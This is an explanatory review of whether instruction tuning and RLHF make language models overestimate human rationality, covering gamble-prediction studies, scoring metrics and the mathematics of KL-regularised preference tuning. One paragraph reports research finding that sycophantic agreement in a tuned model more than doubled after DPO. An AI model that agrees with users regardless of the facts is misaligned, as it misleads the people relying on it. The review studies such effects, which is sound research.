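# Do instruction tuning and RLHF cause language models to overestimate human rationality?

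## What is being predicted, and what tuning changes

Large language models generate text by predicting the next token, or piece of text. Researchers also use them as stand-ins for people, for example to forecast how a population will respond to a policy or what a participant in an experiment will choose. These forecasts often overstate how many people make the choice that a theory of rationality prescribes, and understate how much people disagree. One suspected cause is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, above all instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other is the text the predictor learned from, in which case the error exists before the assistant training begins.

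For example, people can choose either $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. What share of them take the gamble?

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $0 = $6, against $5 for the sure thing, so an agent who maximises expected value takes the gamble every time. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people take it and a language model predicts 80%. The model's prediction is 40 points too high, an error in the direction of the rational agent's 100%.

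### The benchmark

A normative benchmark is the choice that a theory of rationality prescribes. The simplest is the option with the highest expected value. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this benchmark in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They found that when leading models of the time reasoned step by step, their predictions of people's choices were closer to the benchmark than to what people chose.

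It is also a strict benchmark, because someone who values the second $6 less than the first can consistently refuse the gamble. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing each payoff with its worth to the chooser. If that worth is the square root of the dollar amount, the certain $5 scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 3.46 = 1.73, so refusing is the rational choice. People who keep the $5 therefore may not have made a mistake, even though a model that predicts 80% is wrong about what people do.

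People depart from expected value systematically. Liu and colleagues cite the fourfold pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979: people seek risk when a gain is improbable and avoid it when the gain is moderately or highly likely, and they do the opposite with losses. A good predictor of people has to reproduce that pattern, so adding random noise to an expected-value calculation is not enough.

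In games, where a player's payoff depends on what others do, the usual benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For a logic puzzle, the benchmark is the valid answer.

### Two errors, three scores

Rational-agent bias means predicting that people follow a normative benchmark more closely than they do. A model can show this bias by getting the most common choice wrong, as with the $12 gamble, where most people keep the $5 but the model predicts that most will gamble. It can also show the bias by predicting the most common choice correctly but underestimating how much people's choices vary. If the prize were $8, the gamble would be worth $4 and expected value would favour the sure $5. If 20% of people still gambled and the model predicted 5%, it would be right about the majority but would underestimate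 how many people depart from the benchmark.

Sharpening makes the most likely answer more likely without changing which answer is most likely. It exaggerates rationality only where most people follow the benchmark. On the $12 gamble, sharpening an accurate prediction would push it below 40%, away from the rational answer. Evidence that tuned models are overconfident in predicting people's choices therefore does not by itself show that they overestimate human rationality.

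Researchers mostly grade predictions with three scores, which the two errors affect differently. The table applies these scores to invented figures for three versions of the gamble, with prizes of $8, $10 and $12. The stretched model exaggerates how strongly people respond to expected value. The sharpened model predicts every majority choice correctly but understates the size of every minority. The last column gives accuracy, the share of individual choices that match the answer the model rates most likely.

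| | $8 | $10 | $12 | Correlation | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gamble | 20% | 30% | 40% | | | | |
| Perfect prediction | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.59 | 70% |
| Stretched model | 10% | 45% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 63% |
| Sharpened model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.75 | 70% |

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the human shares from one question to the next. It does not change if every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, so a model can exaggerate rationality badly and still score well. The stretched model turns a 20-point range of human behaviour into a 70-point range and predicts the wrong majority choice on the $12 gamble, but its correlation with the human shares is still 1.

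Squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted share and the real one. It reflects both errors, and squaring makes large misses count heavily, so the $12 gamble alone accounts for over four-fifths of the stretched model's total. The two scores can also disagree on real data. When Liu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), its correlation with human choices rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but its squared error worsened from 0.11 to 0.16.

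Negative log-likelihood is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.59 in the table, because people differ and nobody can know which person will gamble. A model that answered 50% every time would score 0.69 and beat both flawed models. Both errors worsen the score, but the score can't be used to distinguish them, as the tie at 0.75 shows. Accuracy can, because sharpening doesn't change which option a model rates most likely. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used accuracy to check whether tuned models had merely become more deterministic.

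### How developers make a tuned model

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give higher probability to each token that actually follows. They again minimise negative log-likelihood, but over text instead of choices. This objective does not favour good answers over common ones. If people who write about gambles mostly prefer the sure money, the model lowers its error by reproducing that preference.

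A model labeled "base" may already have been trained on some assistant-style data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole pipeline of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the base models were trained on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. The rows of the published mix for this second stage add up to about 6% instruction examples and about 8% written-out reasoning. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version will tend to understate the effect of assistant-style training data, because both were trained on some.

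Post-training is all training after the base stage. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but now in example requests paired with good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this stage as imitating ideal responses written by people. Today, other models often generate the responses. For example, Ettinger and colleagues took many answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 for the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

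Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers. OpenAI researchers tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using human preferences between model outputs as the reward (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to converse with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each step. They trained a second model to predict these picks, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that takes less compute and trains on the pairs directly, without reinforcement learning.

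RLHF optimises for approval, and an answer can win approval without being the one most people would give. It is therefore expected to produce a reward tilt, a shift of probability towards highly rewarded answers. Unlike sharpening, a reward tilt can change which answer is most likely. However, the preferences used in training no longer always come from humans. In the preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning version, the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the other from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on these pairs teaches whatever separates a strong model from a weak one, which may well include calculating expected values correctly.

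Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers reached through written steps. It suits mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found it still largely confined to formal settings. In those settings, a model earns no reward for knowing what an ordinary person would get wrong. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If reasoning training makes a model's predictions more rational, the model probably already had some tendency to produce the rational answer.

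Most published tuned models have been through several of these stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that applies eight stages to one base checkpoint, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely go through the RLHF steps only once. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often leave out preference tuning. A matched pair is a base model and its tuned version, from the same developer, tested on the same items. Comparing the two usually shows the joint effect of every stage between them, so a difference can be evidence of an effect of post-training but is not enough to attribute that effect to RLHF.

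### Prediction and own choice

Liu and colleagues asked the models about gambles in three ways: what one participant would choose, what proportion of participants would choose each option, and what "you" would choose. The model has to predict participants' choices in the first two versions and make its own in the third.

An assistant that takes the $12 gamble for itself has made no error, and a user who wants financial advice may want that calculation. The same answer is an error when it is used to predict what other people will choose. Instruction tuning and reasoning training both aim to improve a model's own answers. If tuning causes rational-agent bias, then training a model to answer well must also change its predictions of how other people answer.

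Some tests do not clearly separate predicting a person's choice from making one. The experimental transcripts that Binz and colleagues assembled record each response in the second person ("You press", followed by a key), and the researchers score the probability that a model gives to the key the participant pressed. A base model treats the transcript as a document to continue. A model tuned on conversations in which "you" is the assistant may produce something closer to its own choice, which could account for part of any gap between the two models' scores.

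### Evidence that would identify the cause

Bias in a tuned model may have come from pretraining or from tuning, and Liu and colleagues suggested causes for each. Editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles, so published text may make people seem more rational than they are, which would bias a base model. Raters in RLHF may reward what they expect from a language model rather than what people do, which would introduce bias only during preference tuning.

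To show that tuning makes models overestimate human rationality, a study must at least compare a base model with its tuned version under the same conditions and find that the tuned model's predictions are both further from people's behavior and closer to the rational benchmark. A worse negative log-likelihood shows only that the predictions fit people less well. If only the tuned model writes a chain of thought, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning at test time. Formatting can also affect the result. Binz and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models predicted people worse inside their usual chat template than with plain text, so they used plain text for their main results.

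Researchers need models saved partway through post-training to attribute the bias to one stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several families with such checkpoints, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation, compared a base, an instruction-tuned and a further-tuned model from each of seven lineages, for a total of 21 checkpoints. OLMo 3 also has variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which isolates reasoning training from the stages that normally precede it.

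Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user regardless of the facts, has used this approach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reasoning training. Within the DPO stage, answer pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophancy than pairs that set a strong model's answer against a weak one's. Similar evidence that tuning causes rational-agent bias would be a base model whose predictions are close to the human shares, a jump towards the benchmark at one stage, and a smaller jump when that stage's data is changed. If the base model already predicts that 80% of people take the $12 gamble, later training may add to the error but did not create it.

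## The original finding: models predict people who maximise expected value

Liu and colleagues tested five leading models of spring 2024: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, it almost always predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value, but people chose that gamble much less consistently. The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists but weak evidence about its cause, because it did not compare any base model with its tuned version.

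### The human choices

The human data come from choices13k, a dataset that Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 16 participants answered each problem. Each participant was paid $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one randomly selected problem.

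One of the gambles paid 1 with probability 0.6, 44 with probability 0.1, 48 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 0.6 + 4.4 + 4.8 + 10 = 19.8, although it usually pays only 1. In Bourgin and colleagues' example, the participant chose this gamble, won 50, and then saw that the other gamble would have paid 16.

Participants made each choice five times, and in most problems they saw this feedback after every attempt. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that gave feedback and showed all the probabilities.

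In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) measured how well different theories predict choices in a dataset of the same size from the same project. Expected utility theory, with the worth of each payoff learned from the data, predicted the majority choice in 81% of problems. An unconstrained neural network reached 85%. Participants overweighted low probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky's theory predicts, but by much less than studies usually find.

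### What the models predicted

Liu and colleagues asked models three questions about each problem: what one person would choose, what share of people would choose each option, and what the model itself would choose. They asked Claude 3 Opus only the first question because of the model's cost.

They asked each question in two ways: once requiring the model to answer immediately with no explanation, and once with a chain of thought, which let it multiply payoffs by probabilities before answering.

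For direct predictions of one person, they ran most models 15 to 33 times per problem, once for each participant, and averaged the answers into a share. Chain-of-thought answers did not vary across repeated runs on 1,000 problems, so they ran each problem only once with chain-of-thought, which made every prediction either 0% or 100%. They also ran GPT-4o only once per problem for direct predictions, which they think lowered its correlation with people.

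The table gives the results for predicting one person. The corresponding correlation between people's choices and expected value was 0.48.

| | Correlation with expected value: direct | Chain of thought | Correlation with people: direct | Chain of thought | Squared error against people: direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
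| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.76 | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Every model's predictions followed expected value more closely than people's choices did when the model used chain of thought, and less closely when it predicted directly. The direct predictions were inaccurate, but they show no rational-agent bias on this measure.

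With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in 97% of problems. This percentage comes from the squared error between GPT-4o's predictions and the expected-value choices, which was 0.028. Each prediction and each expected-value choice is either 0 or 1, so the error equals the share of problems on which they differ. The same calculation gives 97% for GPT-4-Turbo, 90% for Llama-3-70B, 88% for Claude 3 Opus and 78% for Llama-3-8B.

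The published squared error between people's choices and expected value is 0.258. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.48 if the human answer to each problem is all-or-nothing too, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used the majority choice. If so, the majority chose the higher-value gamble in about 74% of problems, and GPT-4o predicted that gamble against the majority in at least 23% of all problems. Making an accurate prediction more extreme can't switch it to the option that most people rejected, so GPT-4o's error included a tilt towards the rational choice as well as overconfidence.

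The models' own choices followed expected value about as closely as their predictions of other people's choices did. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.94. For Llama-3-70B, the correlations were 0.84 for its own choices and 0.80 for its predictions. The models may have been working out which gamble was better and giving that answer regardless of who was choosing.

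Changing the description of the person made little difference. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a man or a woman in one of three age groups, its chain-of-thought predictions still correlated with expected value at 0.96 to 0.97. When they told it that the chooser was a monkey, the correlation fell to 0.87. The monkey predictions also matched people's actual choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles. Changing the prompt therefore reduced the bias somewhat without further training.

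### Why reasoning improved one score and worsened the other

For GPT-4-Turbo, chain of thought raised the correlation with people from 0.58 to 0.63 but worsened the squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. Suppose 70% of people choose gamble A. A prediction of 60% has a squared error of 0.01, while a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, although both correctly predict that most people choose A.

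This effect adds up over thousands of problems. If the predictions and the human shares have the same average, then:

squared error = variance of predictions + variance of human shares − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the predictions and the shares move together. Working backwards from the published scores gives approximate values for each term:

| GPT-4-Turbo | Variance of predictions | Variance of human shares | 2 × covariance | Squared error |
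|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| Chain of thought | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.160 |

Reasoning made the predictions move more closely with human choices, which alone would have lowered the error by 0.023. But the predictions were always 0% or 100%, which added 0.046 of variance, so the error rose overall. The correlation still improved because expected value is a fairly good guide to which gamble is more popular.

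By the same formula, predicting 50% for every problem would give a squared error of about 0.05, which is lower than the error of any model in the table. Bourgin and colleagues got even lower errors on the full choices13k dataset with models trained on the human data: 0.040 with a simple linear regression and 0.009 with their best neural network.

When asked what share of people would choose an option, a model can answer anywhere between 0% and 100%. With chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo's squared error on this task was 0.12 and GPT-4o's was 0.13, both lower than when they predicted one person. Their predictions still correlated at 0.85 with expected value. Allowing for disagreement between people made the predictions more accurate but left most of the bias. Some other published results for this task look unreliable. The scores for GPT-4o's direct predictions match Llama-3-70B's chain-of-thought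 scores from the first task to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

The human data contribute to the error too. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared choices13k with a smaller laboratory dataset. The comparison included problems where one gamble is plainly better, because for any amount of money it offers at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. In nearly all of these problems, laboratory participants chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time, compared with 62% to 97% in choices13k.

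Thomas and colleagues could explain over half of the gap between the datasets by assuming that 27.6% of the online participants guessed at random and the rest chose like laboratory participants but with more noise. Under their estimates, only about 72% of participants in choices13k would choose a gamble that 90% of laboratory participants would choose. A model that predicted attentive people perfectly would therefore look overconfident on this dataset. But this noise pulls shares towards 50%, not past it. It can still change the recorded majority when the vote is close and only 16 people answer, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 97% and 74%.

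### What the models did without reasoning

Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions to try to explain them. Expected value fitted poorly, with a squared error of 0.161. Expected utility theory fitted better, at 0.114, which suggests that the predictions took into account that people don't value every extra dollar equally.

The best fit, at 0.098, came from a theory that Peterson and colleagues had developed for the human data. It switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles. When the theory is fitted to people, one weighting is usually linear, taking probabilities at face value, and the other is S-shaped. For GPT-4-Turbo, one was linear and the other was almost flat, as if the model sometimes treated every outcome as equally likely. Equal weighting would value the gamble paying 1, 44,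 48 or 50 at about 36 instead of 19.8.

GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions were partly rational but also contained errors unlike the ones people make when they misjudge probabilities. The predictions had a low correlation with expected value, but the model still did not predict people well.

### Inferring what people like from what they choose

In the second experiment, the models instead saw a person's choice and had to infer what that person liked. The task came from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), in which human participants ranked 47 observed choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item.

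For example, if a person chooses a bag containing a single black candy over a bag containing a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one, that is strong evidence that they like black candies. If another person takes a bag containing a black candy and three others when it is the only bag available, their choice is no evidence that they like black candies.

Psychologists usually model this inference in two steps. The first is a rule for how likely someone is to choose each option, given what they like. Liu and colleagues describe a standard version based on the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

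P(choose option j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

Here U_j is the total utility of the items in option j, and the sum runs over all the options. People usually choose the option they value most but sometimes choose another one. The second step uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to the utilities:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice)

Suppose half of people value a black candy at 2, the other half value it at 0, and everyone values every other candy at 0.5. The bag of four other candies is then worth 2. Someone who likes black candies takes the black one with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(2)) = 0.50. Someone who doesn't like them takes it with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 0.12. If we see a person choose the black candy, the probability that they like black candies rises from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12) = 81%. If the alternative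 had been a single red candy, the probability would have risen only to 68%. If there had been only one bag, both kinds of people would have taken it, so the probability would have stayed at 50%.

In the real task, nobody knows what the other items are worth either, so the full calculation averages over the possible values. The choices can then be ranked by the expected utility of the black candy or by the probability that it is the chooser's favourite. Both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ranking.

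GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 possible pairs and built rankings from the results. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation with people's of 0.97 with chain of thought and 0.65 without it. In a second version, which used electric shocks instead of candies, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models assume people are rational both when predicting their choices and when interpreting them. But "rational" means less here than it does for gambles. The candy model assumes only that people tend to choose what they like, and someone who refuses every gamble with a high expected value can still do that reliably. The task does show that GPT-4o interprets other people's choices much as people do. It can't show that the models overestimate people's rationality, because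 it includes no data on how real people choose candies.

### Whether tuning caused the bias

All five models had probably been through preference tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as finished assistants. Meta released both base and tuned versions of Llama-3, and Liu and colleagues do not specify which they used. They write that all the models are claimed to be aligned with human preferences, which implies the tuned versions. Without a base model for comparison, we can't tell whether tuning created the bias, increased it, reduced it or left it unchanged. Later work compares 120 matched pairs of base and tuned models on lotteries.

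The prompt may also have encouraged rational predictions. It described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Participants read an explanation of the bonus on their screen, but their instructions were only to select option A or B. A model that predicts people will choose the option with the higher expected value could be applying the stated goal literally. The prompt also described a single choice, while the participants chose repeatedly and saw the results. Liu and colleagues varied the temperature (the randomness of the model's answers) and the description of the person choosing, but they do not report a version of the prompt without the stated goal.

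The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the direct prompts stated the same goal and produced much lower correlations with expected value. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.94 when it reasoned first, with no change to its training, so tuning alone doesn't explain its strongly rational predictions. Tuning could still matter if it teaches models to respond to a gamble by calculating its expected value. Reasoning training might have a larger effect, since it makes models write out their reasoning by default.

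Capability is another possible explanation. With chain of thought, Llama-3-70B's correlation with expected value was 0.80, against 0.57 for Llama-3-8B. The two models come from the same family, so the difference may come more from how reliably each does the arithmetic than from how Meta tuned them. A capable enough base model might calculate expected value in the same way.

People also overestimate how rational others are. David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people's predictions of others' choices were closer to risk neutrality (choosing by expected value) than their own choices were. Where people were risk averse or risk seeking, they predicted that others would be too, but less so. Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for the choices13k gambles, so they could not check whether people make errors as large as GPT-4o's.

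A model that overestimates how rational people are, as people themselves do, could have learned this mistake in pretraining or in RLHF. People writing about others may make them seem more rational than they are, and a base model would learn from that text. RLHF raters who make the same mistake may prefer answers that reflect it, and preference tuning would then reinforce it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the stages of post-training may have opposing effects. Besides their suggestions about edited text and RLHF, they propose that instruction tuning on answers written by people could make a model behave more like those people. They did not test any of these ideas. The proposal about instruction tuning is also less convincing for recent models, which are often trained on answers written by other models. Even human-written answers may be a poor guide to human choices, because a person explaining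 which gamble to take may recommend a better one than they would choose themselves.

No replication of the choices13k experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 turned up, although one may exist. The closest later result comes from a number-guessing game. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and in the usual version the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose 0, but most people choose higher numbers. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that researchers from the Higher School of Economics and the University of Lausanne tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on this game, and found that the models overestimated how strategically people play. The bias therefore also appears in some 2025 models, but the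 study tested finished assistants, so the role of tuning remains just as uncertain.

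## How tuning for approval reshapes a probability distribution

Liu and colleagues could not show what tuning changed, but the mathematics of preference tuning gives a prediction. RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the model it started from, and there is an exact formula for the distribution of answers that best balances these two goals. If raters approve of the rational choice more often than people make it, the formula implies a shift towards that choice.

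### The objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as an average reward minus a penalty. For a single prompt with possible answers x:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer x, π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives to x, and r(x) is the reward for x. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The positive number β sets how large an increase in reward is needed to offset a given increase in divergence.

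Without the penalty, the model gets the highest average reward by giving all its probability to the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average.

To find the optimum with the penalty, first combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )

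The values of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Under π*, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). A large β makes that factor close to 1 for every answer, so tuning barely changes the model, while a small β magnifies the effect of every difference in reward.

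The reference model is usually the model after instruction tuning, so the formula describes only what preference tuning adds. DPO has the same optimum.

### Tilting and sharpening the same gamble

Suppose people can choose either $5 for certain or a 1% chance of $400. The gamble has an expected value of $4, which is less than the sure $5. But people tend to like long shots, so suppose 60% of them take the gamble, and the reference model also picks it 60% of the time. Suppose also that raters give the safe answer a reward exactly β higher than the gamble's.

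The gamble's weight stays at 0.6, while the safe answer's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09. Dividing by the total of 1.69 gives 36% for the gamble and 64% for the safe answer. The average reward is then 0.64β and the penalty is 0.12β, for a net of 0.52β. Keeping the gamble at 60% would net 0.40β, and always choosing the safe answer would net only 0.08β, because the penalty would cancel nearly all the reward.

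Sharpening has a different effect on the same starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16, and renormalising raises the gamble's probability from 60% to 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%.

| | Gamble | Safe option | Expected negative log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and reference model | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Sharpened model | 69% | 31% | 0.69 | 60% |
| Tilted model | 36% | 64% | 0.80 | 40% |

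Both changes worsen the negative log-likelihood, but only the tilt lowers accuracy.

A smaller tilt can also change the most likely answer. The two options become equally likely when the safe answer's reward advantage reaches β × log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41β. If 90% of people took the gamble, the advantage would have to be 2.2β. Raters who approve of rational choices should therefore change a model's most likely answer mainly on questions that divide people fairly evenly.

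β matters just as much. With the reward advantage fixed at 1, the gamble's final probability is 58% if β is 10, 36% if β is 1, and below 0.01% if β is 0.1.

Sharpening is also a special case of the formula. If the reward for each answer is β × log π₀(x), then multiplying each probability by exp(reward / β) squares it. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, explain that any preference-tuned model can be written as a tilt by some implied reward, even if its developers never used an explicit one. A tuned model that fits the formula is therefore no evidence of a push towards rationality, because showing such a push requires knowing what raters reward.

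Raters may reward familiarity as well as rationality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, attributes much of the loss of variety in tuned models to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. This preference would sharpen the model's distribution. If raters in the example rewarded familiarity by β × log π₀(x) and also gave the safe option its advantage of β, the gamble's probability would be 45%. The model would look less rational than under the tilt alone, even though raters favoured the rational option just as much.

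### How raters can change a choice without judging it

The formula applies to whole responses, and many different responses can end in the same choice. Suppose the reference model answers immediately 75% of the time and picks the gamble in 75% of those responses. In the other 25% it calculates the expected values first and picks the gamble in only 15% of them. Overall it still picks the gamble 60% of the time.

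Now suppose raters like to see a calculation and give any response that contains one an extra reward of β, whichever option the model picks. The gamble's probability falls to 46% and it is no longer the most likely answer, even though no rater preferred either option. This example is invented, but the effect is plausible because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions became far more rational when it wrote out its reasoning. Rewarding answers that look careful could therefore make a model favor options with higher expected value, as if raters had preferred those options.

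### Why minority answers disappear

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine whether a tuned model reproduces the division of opinion among its raters. They use the standard assumption in RLHF, the Bradley–Terry model, under which rewards determine how many raters prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

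If 51% of raters prefer one answer, it gets a slightly higher reward, and a model trained without a penalty would always give that answer. With the penalty and β = 1, the tuned model's share for answer a is:

p₀(a) q(a) / (p₀(a) q(a) + p₀(b) q(b))

Here q is the share of raters who prefer each answer, and p₀ is the reference model's probability for it, counting only these two answers. The tuned model's probabilities match the raters' shares only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If 49% of raters prefer answer A but the reference model gives it 1%, the tuned model will also give it about 1%. In the extreme form, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model almost completely disregards a minority preference. This can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

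In this example, the extreme prediction comes from the reference model, and preference tuning does not correct it. A lower β would give the raters' preferences more weight relative to the reference model.

Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model divided preferences more evenly. They suspect length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and usually shrinks with every extra token. A forecast such as "A" or "60%" is only a few tokens long, so length should contribute less to collapse in forecasts than in open-ended writing.

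They also propose a different penalty, designed to make the model's answers match the raters' preferences. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But a model that matches raters' preferences can still be wrong about people's choices. With β = 1, the reward advantage in the gamble example means that 73% of raters prefer the safe answer, so a model that matched them would give the gamble a probability of 27%. That is further from the 60% of people who choose the gamble than the 36% that ordinary RLHF gives.

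GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training often leads to narrow outputs. Mode collapse means that a model gives only one or a few of the good answers available. They start from the ratio between any two answers at the optimum:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If β is 0.001, reportedly a common value, and two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times likelier than the other. Rare correct answers remain rare in reasoning training because every correct answer typically earns the same reward. Equal rewards cancel out of the ratio, so two correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

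To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model gave only one of the numbers by the end. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. With equal rewards, 1 should still be more likely at the exact optimum, so the optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2. The training process itself must have caused some of the collapse.

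The theory assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model can represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the second assumption.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicts that when the model can only approximate the optimum, a small β favours the approximation that gets the most reward, no matter how much of the reference model's variety it loses.

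Researchers also disagree about what causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximisation and holds that the KL penalty only works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, because a probability above zero can still be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

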